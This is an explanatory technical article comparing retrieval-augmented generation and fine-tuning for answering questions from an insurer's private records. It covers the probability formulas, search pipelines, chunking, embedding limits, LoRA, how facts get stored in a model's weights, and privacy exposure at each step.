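# Retrieval-augmented language models and fine-tuning on private data: accuracy, privacy and control

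## Two places for private data: the prompt and the weights

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and fine-tuning are two ways to make a general-purpose language model answer questions from an organisation's own records. With RAG, a search program fetches the relevant records when a question arrives and puts them in the model's prompt with the question. With fine-tuning, the organisation trains the model further on its records beforehand, which changes the model's weights.

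Both are in commercial use. The European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the results, reports that 38% used RAG, 21% used fine-tuning, and 27% used models without either.

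### What a language model works from

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculation is arithmetic with a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. After training, the weights stay the same no matter what users ask.

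The prompt is all the text the model receives for one answer. It includes the user's question, the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents that other software has added.

Write θ for the weights, x for the prompt and y for the answer, made up of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. The probability of a whole answer is then a product, which Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, set out in much this form:

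p(y | x; θ) = p(y₁ | x; θ) × p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂; θ) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Apart from the tokens already produced, only the prompt x and the weights θ stand to the right of it, so a fact can enter the answer only through one of them. A company's claim files were never in the text that the model's developer collected, so θ contains nothing from them, and the model has no information from them unless somebody puts them in x.

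The model will still produce an answer, because the formula gives probabilities for any prompt. A general model asked what a particular company paid on a particular claim may well give a plausible but invented sum. Such an answer is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or that the model's sources do not support. Public facts cause a milder version of this problem, because they go out of date while θ stays fixed. In their survey of the field, *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, Sunil, Shravya V and colleagues (2026) consider this fixed knowledge a particular problem in medicine, finance and current affairs, where facts change often.

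### The two methods in symbols

Let q be the user's question and D the organisation's records. Retrieval picks from D a few passages R that seem to match q, and puts both in the prompt. The model answers from

p(y | q, R; θ).

Fine-tuning runs the training procedure again, this time on D, and replaces θ with new weights θ′. The model answers from

p(y | q; θ′).

Some fine-tuning methods freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, in which case θ′ stands for both sets together. Retrieval puts the records to the left of the semicolon, as text used for one answer, while fine-tuning puts them to the right, as changes to the weights that last until someone trains the model again.

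R is a handful of passages that a person can read, while θ′ may be billions of numbers, and nobody can point to the ones that hold a given claim file. A record that the search passes over contributes no text to a retrieval-based answer, whereas every record in D used for fine-tuning has some effect, however slight, on θ′ and so on every later answer. An organisation can also combine the methods by fine-tuning a model and then giving it retrieved passages, which amounts to p(y | q, R; θ′).

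The combined form is in fact where the name began. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, coined "retrieval-augmented generation" for a system with two memories. The "parametric" memory was the weights of BART, a language model with 400 million of them. The "non-parametric" memory was a searchable store holding the whole of Wikipedia as of December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words or less. One version of the system worked out the probability of an answer separately for each of the best-matching passages z, then added the results, giving more weight to the passages that matched the question better:

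p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x; η) × p(y | x, z; θ),

where η is the weights of the retriever, the component that picks the passages. The usual arrangement today is simpler and puts all the chosen passages into one prompt.

Lewis and colleagues also trained part of the retriever and all of BART on example questions and answers. They kept only the store and the component that indexes it fixed. Today this would be called retrieval plus fine-tuning. RAG came to mean retrieval without changing the model's weights only later, once general models were good enough to use retrieved text without special training.

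The separate store attracted so much interest because replacing it can change a system's answers without changing the weights, as one of their experiments shows. Alongside the original 2018 store, they built a second from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia, and they listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between the two dates. They then asked the system who held each post, using identical weights in every run. With the 2016 store it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 store 68% of the 2018 leaders. When store and year did not match, the scores fell to 12% and 4%.

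The model's weights still supply some of the text when a system uses retrieval. When Lewis and colleagues gave BART the words "The Sun" without retrieval, it completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*. In the full system, the retrieved passage mattered for starting a title but hardly for finishing it. An answer from a retrieval system can therefore mix text from the store with material from training, without showing which parts came from which source.

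### An insurer with three kinds of records

The example throughout is an invented insurer. It revises its policy manual every month. Its 40,000 customer claim files contain addresses, bank details and medical reports. Only the personnel department may read its salary records. The insurer wants its staff to be able to ask questions about all this material in plain language.

Suppose a claims handler asks on 10 April, "A pipe burst while the customer was away for five weeks. Does the household policy cover the damage?" The March manual covered homes left empty for up to 30 days, and the April revision raised the limit to 45.

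With retrieval, the search program compares the question with the manual, finds the April paragraph on empty homes and adds it to the prompt. The model has the same weights as in March, but the prompt now contains the figure 45, so the answer should be yes. In April the insurer only had to replace a file. The search may still return the wrong text, such as a paragraph about frozen pipes or a March copy that somebody forgot to remove.

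With fine-tuning, the insurer trained the model in March on the March manual. On 10 April the prompt contains only the question. If the training worked, the model answers no, which was correct until the end of March. The insurer has to retrain the model after each revision or accept outdated answers until it does, and the handler gets no paragraph to check the answer against.

If an employee in the claims department asks what the head of the department earns, a retrieval system can check who is asking before it searches the salary records. A model fine-tuned on those records uses the same weights for every user, so it could reveal the salary to anyone who can query it.

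### Four properties that go by the name of safety

People who call one of these systems safe may mean any of four things, each involving a different person who might cause the harm.

An answer is true if it agrees with the facts and, for the insurer, with the current version of the manual. A claims handler who asks a routine question and gets a wrong answer may turn down a valid claim without intending any harm. Insurers that responded to EIOPA cited hallucinations more than any other risk, ahead of cybersecurity and data protection.

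Confidentiality means that nobody learns anything about the records from the system's outputs that they have no right to know, including whether a record exists. Arzanipour and colleagues give the example of someone who questions a medical assistant to find out whether a certain diagnosis appears in its store, and so learns something about a named patient without seeing the file.

They sort attackers by whether the person can see the system's internal workings as well as its answers, and whether the person already knows some of the data. At the insurer, an outsider using the customer chatbot has neither advantage and is the weakest kind of attacker. A curious employee who has handled some of the claim files knows part of the data but sees only the answers. An engineer at the model's supplier may be able to inspect the weights without having seen any of the files. If the supplier also does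 the fine-tuning, that engineer has both advantages and is the strongest kind.

Refusal of harmful requests concerns whether the model declines when, for example, a user asks for a forged repair invoice to support a false claim. It has little to do with the insurer's records. The danger comes from the person asking, who may be an employee or an outsider, and from the supplier, which normally carries out the safety training that teaches the model to refuse and may do it badly.

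The last property is integrity against tampering, which means that nobody without the authority to do so can change the system's answers by altering the records, the training data or the weights. The obvious threats are an employee with editing rights to the manual and a supplier that ships an altered model. Outsiders are a less obvious threat to the insurer. Customers, garages and doctors write much of what is in a claim file, so an outsider can get text into the records by posting a letter.

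A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. If it gives the claims employee the head of department's exact salary, the answer is true but breaches confidentiality, while a made-up salary would be false but keep the real one confidential. A model that refuses every request for a forged invoice may still repeat a false sentence that somebody planted in the manual.

### The common view

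Most advice to organisations treats retrieval as the safer choice because the data stay outside the model. DLA Piper describe RAG as a way to keep control over sources and reduce the risk of hallucination without changing the weights, and fine-tuning as more expensive and complex. *LLMs with retrieval augmented generation*, which the privacy professionals' association IAPP published for its members, also distinguishes RAG from training because RAG leaves the model unchanged.

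The fullest official statement is *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) by the DSK, the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities. The DSK notes that the system builds a new enlarged prompt for each question and that this prompt, unlike training data, does not alter the model. The records therefore stay in a database, where the operator can correct or delete them, tell people what it holds about them, and limit each employee to the records relevant to their role. The authorities write that nobody can control which user gets access to which information inside a language model. They conclude that an operator who meets the other legal requirements can use retrieval even for specially protected data, such as health records, as long as nobody trains the model on that data.

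The authorities do not present this as a guarantee. They say the facts in an answer would ideally come entirely from the records, with the model supplying only the language, but current systems do not always work that way. Any personal data the model took in during its original training remain in the model. Attackers can also try to work out which records the store contains, or plant false ones in it.

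The phrase "outside the model" is accurate only about where the records are stored. The model processes the retrieved passages every time it answers, and if the supplier runs the model on its own computers, pieces of the claim files go to the supplier along with the questions. The DSK see a way to avoid this. Because the facts come from the store, a smaller model may be enough, and the organisation may be able to run it on its own machines. An insurer that sends its prompts to an outside supplier does not get this advantage.

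The common view depends on an assumption about each of the four properties. For truth, the search must find the right passage and the model must follow it. For confidentiality, text placed in a prompt must not reach the wrong reader. For refusal, unchanged weights must mean unchanged behaviour, even when the prompt is full of new material. For integrity, a store of documents must be easier to guard than a set of training data. Only their shared premise, that retrieval leaves θ unchanged, is true by definition.

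## How retrieval supplies data at query time

Retrieval can improve an answer only if the passages R that it adds to the prompt contain the information needed to answer the question. Several programs, run in sequence, determine what R contains, and much of their work happens before anyone asks a question. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems, divides the process into three stages: indexing prepares the documents, retrieval selects passages for a question, and generation produces the answer.

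### The pipeline, step by step

Indexing begins with software that extracts the text from PDFs, scans and word-processor files and removes page numbers, repeated headers and similar clutter. The software then cuts the text into passages called chunks, each of which the system stores and retrieves as a unit. A separate neural network, the embedding model, turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Similar texts get embeddings that are close together. The embeddings go into an index, a database that can quickly find the embeddings closest to a given one. The insurer has to repeat these steps for every part of the manual that changes.

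When the claims handler asks about the burst pipe, the embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers too, and the search returns the chunks with the closest lists. Another model, called a reranker, then scores each of these chunks by processing it together with the question. This usually gives a better judgement than comparing two lists computed separately, but it is slower because the reranker has to run once for every chunk, so systems use it only on the results of the first search. The software then pastes the best chunks into the prompt with the question and the standing instructions, and the language model generates the answer.

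Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, built a typical retrieval pipeline over Wikipedia articles about events in 2024. They split the articles into 1,000-token chunks, with a 300-token overlap between neighbouring chunks. For each question, the search returned 20 chunks, a reranker cut these to four, and they prompted the model to answer only from the supplied text. The model therefore received at most about 4,000 tokens of the collection per question, regardless of the collection's size.

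### Keyword search and embedding search

The older way to search is by matching words. Its standard formula, BM25 ("Best Matching 25"), gives a chunk d a score for a question q. In the form that Sunil and colleagues print, with their setting k renamed c, it is

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (c + 1) / [ f(t, d) + c × (1 − b + b × |d| / L) ].

The sum runs over the words t that occur in both the question and the chunk. IDF(t) is larger for words that occur in fewer chunks, so "subsidence" counts for more than "policy". The term f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk. As this number grows, the fraction levels off towards c + 1, so a tenth mention adds very little. The chunk's length is |d|, and L is the average chunk length. The setting b controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long chunks, which match more words by chance.

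BM25 is good at finding exact strings. Anthropic's 2024 engineering post *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example of a search for "Error code TS-999". An embedding model may return text about error codes in general, while BM25 looks for that exact string. The insurer's claim numbers and clause numbers pose the same problem for embedding models. However, BM25 can't match different terms for the same thing. If the handler types "burst pipe" and the manual uses the trade term "escape of water", the score is zero because the two share no words.

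Embedding search can bridge that gap. It usually compares two lists by their cosine, which is their dot product (multiply the lists number by number and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths. Real embeddings often have between 768 and 4,096 numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Let the handler's question be q = (0.6, 0.8, 0), let passage A, the April paragraph on empty homes, be (0.8, 0.6, 0), and let passage B, a paragraph on frozen pipes, be (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each list has length 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the cosine is simply the dot product:

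cos(q, A) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96

cos(q, B) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

Passage A ranks first. The score measures only similarity, so a forgotten March copy of passage A would have almost the same embedding and could easily rank just as high.

Because the two kinds of search fail on different questions, many systems run both and merge the results by rank fusion, which scores each chunk by its positions in the two lists. In tests on code, fiction and scientific papers, Anthropic found that combining embeddings with BM25 worked better than embeddings alone.

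### What a top-k cut-off does

The search sorts the chunks by score and keeps the first k. With k = 1, the handler's prompt contains only passage A, and with k = 2 it contains both. There is no minimum score, so the model receives k chunks even if the store has nothing on the subject. If the answer depends on more than k chunks, some will be missing. For example, if somebody asks which March claims involved an empty home and 60 files match, then with k = 20 and one chunk per file, at most 20 of those files can reach the prompt, and nothing in the prompt shows that the rest exist.

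Raising k helps up to a point. Anthropic tried 5, 10 and 20 chunks and got the best results with 20. In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani (2026) found that quality dropped with a small model, Mistral-8B, once the retrieved text exceeded roughly 2,500 tokens. The best k therefore depends on how much text the model can use, and an insurer has to find it by testing.

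### What chunking loses

Suppose the April paragraph on burst pipes is a little longer than in the earlier example, and the software cuts it in two:

- Chunk 1: "We pay for damage from burst pipes in a home left empty for up to 45 days."
- Chunk 2: "From October to April this applies only if the customer turned off the water or left the heating on."

The handler asks about a customer who was away for five weeks. Chunk 1 matches the question closely. Chunk 2 mentions neither pipes nor empty homes, and its subject is "this", which refers to a sentence in another chunk, so it can easily rank below the retrieval cut-off. If it does, the model answers yes and correctly quotes the current manual, even though the customer had left the water on and the heating off.

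One of the chunking methods in *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026), in which a language model chooses the boundaries, put a legal rule in one chunk and its exception in the next. The rule, in section 112 of the German Civil Code, lets a minor who runs an authorised business make the contracts that the business involves. The next sentence of the section excludes contracts for which the minor's representative would need a court's approval.

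They compared 21 ways of indexing the code on 525 questions that laypeople had asked about everyday problems in ordinary language, and measured recall, the share of the relevant sections that appeared among the top ten results. Chunks that followed the code's own subsections and sections had the highest recall, 47% and 46% respectively, so even the best method missed more than half of the relevant sections. Fixed-size windows and chunks with model-chosen boundaries did worst.

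A common remedy is to overlap neighbouring chunks so that a sentence near a boundary appears in both. The evidence that this helps is poor. Prior and colleagues used overlapping fixed-size windows, which still ranked near the bottom in their comparison. Bennani found that overlap had no benefit on general-knowledge questions and that indexing required more resources.

Anthropic used a language model to write a short introduction to each chunk, saying which document it comes from and what it is about. This reduced the share of relevant material missing from the top 20 results from 5.7% to 3.7%. Giving BM25 the same introductions reduced it to 2.9%, and adding a reranker that cut 150 candidates to 20 reduced it to 1.9%. In Prior and colleagues' test on the Civil Code, however, chunks with introductions did worse than plain sections and subsections, and adding introductions to subsections increased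 the time to build the index from three minutes to 38. A section of a statute may need less introduction than a paragraph from a company report. For a manual with numbered clauses, splitting the text at the clauses and keeping each rule with its exceptions is cheaper and looks like the better first step.

That measure fails when the exceptions are far apart, as they can be in insurance. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a test of how well models apply rules, includes a construction policy modelled on London market wordings. The policy never pays to repair a defective part, but it pays for damage that the defect causes to other property. It does not pay for damage done merely to reach the defect, except on projects worth £100 million or more. For design defects, that exception applies only if the project is worth at least £500 million.

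A chunk missing from the prompt can reverse the answer. For example, builders on a £600 million project damaged a structurally sound wall to reach a design defect, and the question is whether the insurance policy pays. With all the rules in the prompt, the answer is yes. Without the £500 million rule, the answer is no. If the design rule is also missing, the answer changes back to yes, and if the £100 million rule is missing too, it changes to no again.

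Cross-references cause similar losses. *CRAwLeR* (2026) tests legal search on chunks that a reader can identify as the answer only by following their references to other chunks. None of the methods Prior and colleagues tried follows such references.

### How much a single embedding can represent

Even with perfect chunks, embedding search has to squeeze everything that might make a chunk relevant into one list of numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on what this can achieve. Take n documents whose embeddings have d numbers each and length 1. Require that for every possible set of k documents, some question embedding gives all k of them a higher score than any other document, by a gap of at least 2γ. There are C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) such sets, and the theorem states that

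C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

The proof is a packing argument. Because of the required gap, any two different sets need question embeddings at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question embeddings therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows as the radius to the power d, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small balls fit.

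For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the theorem's minimum embedding size is 12 numbers for k = 2, 52 for k = 10, 425 for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 numbers, so the theorem alone hardly restricts a system that fetches ten or twenty chunks. Weller and colleagues argue that the true requirement is much higher. When they adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the right answers, without using any text, they needed more than 18 numbers for 100 documents and k = 2, compared with the theorem's minimum of 4.

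The LIMIT test contains 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like, and questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with exactly two right documents. Embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100 results, while BM25 was almost perfect. In a version with 46 documents and synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and one leading embedding model's fell by 39%. These results are probably the clearest demonstration of why systems combine embedding models with BM25.

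This result is weaker evidence for a shortage of dimensions. Weller and colleagues calculated that embeddings of 12 numbers are enough for the 46-document version, yet models with embeddings of thousands of numbers failed it. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) then proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the widest possible gap needs a number of dimensions proportional to k × log(n/k), where n is the number of documents. For a fixed k, the requirement grows only with the logarithm of n, which helps explain how embeddings of 768 numbers can search 20 million passages.

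Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced the practical problem to how models embed questions. On 20 datasets, they kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known correct answers to calculate a good embedding for each question. These embeddings achieved recall of 95% or more on nearly every dataset, while those that models produced for the same questions rarely reached 50% and often stayed below 25%. Training on example questions did not fix this. On a benchmark of difficult questions that share few words with their answers, one model reached 98% on its training questions but only 25% on new ones.

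So there is usually a point in the index whose nearest chunks are the right ones, but the model does not map the question to that point. Wikum and colleagues also constructed an artificial task that a small network could solve, but on which a broad class of training methods provably needs exponentially many steps to do better than chance. It is unknown whether insurance questions resemble that task. For the insurer, longer embeddings are unlikely to fix the problem, and keyword search and a reranker are more promising. Another option is a model that stores several embeddings per text. After training, one such model found 99.8% of the right documents for new LIMIT questions.

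### Live records and repeated searches

Many questions at the insurer can be answered from a database field. If a handler asks whether the company has paid claim 20417, the model can write a structured request, called a tool call. Ordinary software runs it against the claims database and adds the result to the prompt. The request may be a database query or go through an API, a fixed interface through which one program gets data from another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats a call to a corporate database as a form of RAG and recommends it for time-sensitive information, such as financial or logistics data. The notation of the previous section still applies, except that R is now a record instead of a passage.

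A live database query returns the current payment status, whereas a chunk is only as recent as the last indexing run. The query can also count all 40,000 files or add up their values, which no top-k search can do, and the result takes up only a line or two of the prompt. But it can only retrieve what the database stores in fields, so it misses a remark on page six of a medical report. A badly written query can also return the wrong record.

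A model can also use agentic retrieval, in which it searches several times, reading the results and writing a new query until it has enough information. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SagaScale* on 1,124 questions about 103 complete novels, using 12 models released by mid-2025. Average accuracy was 48.1% with a single search that returned three chunks and 55.8% with up to eight searches. Of the questions that no model could answer after one search, 72.6% were answered correctly by at least one model when it could search again. This suggests that the single search had limited the models' accuracy.

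Repeated search takes more computation, because the model has to run again after each result, and it does not help every model. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 48.8% to 40.3%. All the models were less accurate on questions where they made more searches. Du and colleagues think that these questions were harder and that the extra chunks brought in misleading text.

### Prompts that hold all the documents

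The simplest alternative is to leave out the search and put everything in the prompt. This works only if the material fits in the context window, the maximum length of a prompt. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) gives its size as about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 and between 128,000 and a million in some recent models. In 2024 Anthropic advised customers with less than 200,000 tokens of material, about 500 pages, to do without retrieval. At that ratio, a 400-page manual comes to 160,000 tokens and fits in a million-token window. The insurer's 40,000 claim files, at ten pages each, come to 160 million tokens, which is 160 times what that window can hold.

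When a collection fits in the prompt, including all of it can produce more accurate answers than retrieval. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked two small OpenAI models 162 safety questions about three factory machines. The models answered 73.1% correctly with all three manuals in the prompt and 65.4% with embedding search. The long prompt averaged 247,754 tokens and cost about 12 cents per question, 26 times as much as the retrieval prompt, which averaged 8,399 tokens and cost less than half a cent. Response times did not differ significantly. Prompt caching, in which the supplier keeps a processed prompt for reuse, can narrow the cost gap. Anthropic said it could save up to 90%, which would leave the long prompt about three times as expensive as the retrieval prompt.

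Du and colleagues found the same advantage on novels. When the book fitted in the context window, providing the full text beat repeated search by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The result depended heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.6% with the full text, while GPT-4.1 mini reached only 49.6%, slightly less than with repeated search.

On company accounts, the result was the opposite, with retrieval scoring higher than putting the whole document in the prompt. *FinSAgent* (2026) presents a system that plans several searches through the annual reports that American companies file. Its average correctness rating was 3.32, against 2.98 for a strong model with the whole report in its prompt. The comparison comes from the system's own developers, but *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) cites work in which accuracy fell as prompts grew longer even under perfect retrieval,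 so a model can fail to use a fact that is in its prompt.

The better method also depends on the type of question. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) reports from an earlier benchmark that long prompts do better at reasoning and comparison, while retrieval does better when the documents don't contain the answer and the model should say so. On this evidence, a long prompt can replace a single search when the collection is small, the model handles long text well and the organisation can bear the cost. It is uncertain whether a long prompt has an advantage over a well-planned series of searches. The insurer could put the whole manual in the prompt, fetch one customer's complete file by its claim number and search the remaining files only when a question requires it.

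| Route | Freshness | Cost per question | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search over chunks | Date of the last indexing | Low | A collection of any size, but only k chunks at a time |
| Database query or API call | Live | Low | All records, but only what the fields hold |
| Repeated search | Date of the last indexing, or live if the model can query databases | Several runs of the model | Evidence scattered over many passages |
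| All documents in the prompt | Date of the loaded files | High, lower with caching | The full text, if it fits |

### Where the private text now exists

Each step of the pipeline leaves private text, or something computed from it, in another place. For the insurer the places are:

1. **Source files.** The manual, the claim files and the salary records stay in the systems where staff maintain them.
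2. **Chunk store.** It holds the same text again, cleaned and cut up, with some sentences twice if chunks overlap. Keyword search adds an index of which words occur in which chunk.
3. **Embeddings.** The index holds at least one list of numbers for each chunk. A person cannot read them, but they come from the text and carry information about it.
4. **Prompt.** Retrieved chunks and database records sit in it next to the user's question. In a longer conversation they may stay there for later questions, and a prompt cache can keep them after the answer.
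5. **Answer.** Whatever the model repeats from the records appears on the user's screen and in any saved chat.
6. **Logs.** Operators often record questions, retrieved chunks, prompts and answers in order to trace faults.
7. **Suppliers' servers.** Any of these steps may run on another company's computers, and how long that company keeps the data depends on its terms.

Bodea and colleagues stress that leaks can start at many points along the pipeline and that each point needs its own protection. Suppliers can receive far more than the few chunks that go into a prompt. Hamilton and colleagues used an OpenAI model to compute their embeddings and OpenAI's storage to hold them, so the supplier had the entire collection before anyone asked a question. A supplier also receives the entire collection if its language model writes the introductions to the chunks, because the model needs each full document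 to do so. To keep its claim files in house, the insurer would have to run the embedding model, the index and the reranker on its own machines, as well as the language model.

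## How fine-tuning stores data in a model

After fine-tuning stores records in a model's weights, whether the model can answer questions from them depends on the kind of training, how often and in how many wordings each fact appears in the training data, and the order of the words.

### The training step

Training on a text repeats one calculation many times. The software gives the model the start of a sentence from the manual, such as "We pay for damage from burst pipes in a home left empty for up to", and looks up the probability that the model gives to the token that actually follows, "45". The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, added up over all the tokens in the training data:

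L(θ) = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ).

If the model gives "45" a probability of 2%, that token adds −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.9 to the loss. At 90%, it adds about 0.1.

The software then computes the gradient ∇L, which contains one number for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. It moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ).

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In the recent fine-tuning experiments described below it is usually between 0.00002 and 0.0003.

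A toy model with two weights shows how fine-tuning stores a fact in weights that also affect other answers. Let the score for an answer be w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are signals computed from the prompt, and let both weights be 0.5. A prompt about burst pipes gives the signals (1, 1) and a score of 1.0. A prompt about stolen bicycles gives (1, 0) and a score of 0.5. To raise the burst-pipe score, the gradient step adds the same amount to both weights, say 0.1. This raises the burst-pipe score to 1.2, but it also raises the bicycle score to 0.6, although no training text mentioned bicycles.

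A real model has billions of weights, and most of them usually take part in predicting every token. Training on one sentence of the manual therefore changes a huge number of weights very slightly, and the same weights also serve everything else the model can do. Researchers can narrow down where the information is stored, but only to a type of layer. *RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that certain layers work somewhat like a lookup table, in which one matrix matches patterns in the text and the next supplies content that goes with them.

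### Continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Organisations can choose between three kinds of training, which differ in what they reward.

| Training | Material | What the update makes more probable | Mainly teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | Raw documents | Every next token of the documents | Content and vocabulary |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Questions with desired answers | The tokens of the desired answers | Format, tone and how to respond to a type of request |
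| Reinforcement learning | Questions and a way to score answers | Those of the model's own answers that score well | Choosing and using what the weights already hold |

Continued pre-training on the manual makes the model good at continuing the manual's text, but a model trained only on documents may not learn to use that text to answer users' questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example questions and answers. Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, say its main effect is to teach a model the genre of following requests. They cite OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion weights that was fine-tuned on tens of thousands of demonstrations. People preferred its answers to those of the raw GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

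In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers, and a program, another model or a person scores them. Chatbot developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model to predict those preferences and use its predictions as the scores. For factual questions, the score can be whether the answer is right.

Xu and colleagues trained a model on 170,000 news articles in three stages. Continued pre-training put the articles into the weights. Supervised fine-tuning then taught the model to write out a relevant passage from memory before answering, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for producing the right passage and the right answer. The last stage raised the share of English test questions it answered correctly from 28.4% to 35.1%. So some of the facts were already in the weights before reinforcement learning, but the model could not yet use them.

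### LoRA

Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, took 1.2 terabytes of graphics-card memory for GPT-3, and each fine-tuned copy filled 350 gigabytes of storage. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) reduced both by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them.

Most weights belong to matrices, rectangular tables of numbers by which the model multiplies its intermediate results. LoRA replaces a matrix W with

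W′ = W + BA.

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The user sets the rank, r, far below d and k. Training changes only B and A.

Suppose W is a 3 × 3 matrix and r = 1. B is a single column, say (1, 2, 3), and A is a single row, say (4, 5, 6). Their product has the rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18), so six trained numbers change all nine entries of W. However, every row of the change is a multiple of (4, 5, 6). A higher rank allows more varied changes.

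The saving grows with the size of the matrix. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16:

- W has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers, all frozen.
- B has 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, and A has 16 × 4096 = 65,536.
- Training therefore changes 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of 16.8 million.

A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves as before. After training, the operator can add BA to W, so that the model runs as fast as the original. Alternatively, the operator can keep B and A in a separate file, called an adapter, and load it when needed.

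Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting a model to a task requires only a low-rank change. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough for tasks they tried, although the matrices had 12,288 rows. When they adapted two kinds of matrix at rank 4, training needed 350 gigabytes of memory and produced a 35-megabyte adapter file. Accuracy was about the same as with full fine-tuning, or better. They adapted only matrices in the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes a broader version that adds B and A to every linear layer.

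*LoRA* mostly tested skills, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or turning a question into a database query. Large numbers of new facts seem harder to fit into an adapter. In the news experiment, an ordinary model with 8 billion weights answered 6.8% of the English questions before training, 21.4% after LoRA and 26.9% after full fine-tuning. A model with 14 billion weights showed a similar gap. An insurer can probably get a particular letter style from a small adapter, but fitting the facts from 40,000 claim files into one is much harder.

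### Why facts need repetition and variation

During a single pass over the manual, the sentence about empty homes contributes to one small step, which seldom raises the probability of "45" enough. A much larger step would disturb everything else that depends on the same weights. After enough passes, the model can recite the text, but it may still fail to answer questions about it.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this with 100,000 invented people. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, giving date and place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on only these biographies, then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and asked the same questions about the other half.

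A model trained on one biography per person, repeated 540 times, predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, but answered only 9.7% of questions about those facts correctly. When it was trained on five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly. With five copies of the same six sentences, shuffled but not reworded, it answered 70% correctly.

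To find the cause, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal numbers at different points in the text. In the model trained on single biographies, the classifiers identified the employer with only 2% accuracy until the word just before it, where accuracy jumped to 100%. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding text, roughly "born on 2 October 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta", which a question containing only the person's name doesn't supply. After training on varied biographies, the classifiers could read all six facts almost perfectly right after the name.

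Claim files look like the bad case, because each file states most of its facts once and forms put them in the same order every time. The exact percentages will not apply to a commercial model, because the models tested had only 124 million weights and no other knowledge, while a commercial model has already been trained on many kinds of text about people and events. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that training on varied biographies of some people improved answers about others who had only one biography, so a general model may already have part of this benefit.

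### The reversal curse

Rewording a fact does not help a model recall it in reverse if every wording presents it in the same direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each in 30 wordings. When the description came first in training, the model named the person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it gave the description from the name 50.0% of the time. When the questions were reversed, accuracy fell to 0.1% and 0.0% respectively, and the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

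If every claim file gives the claim number before the address, a model trained on the files might be able to answer "What address does claim 20417 concern?" but not "Which claim concerns 8 Mill Lane?"

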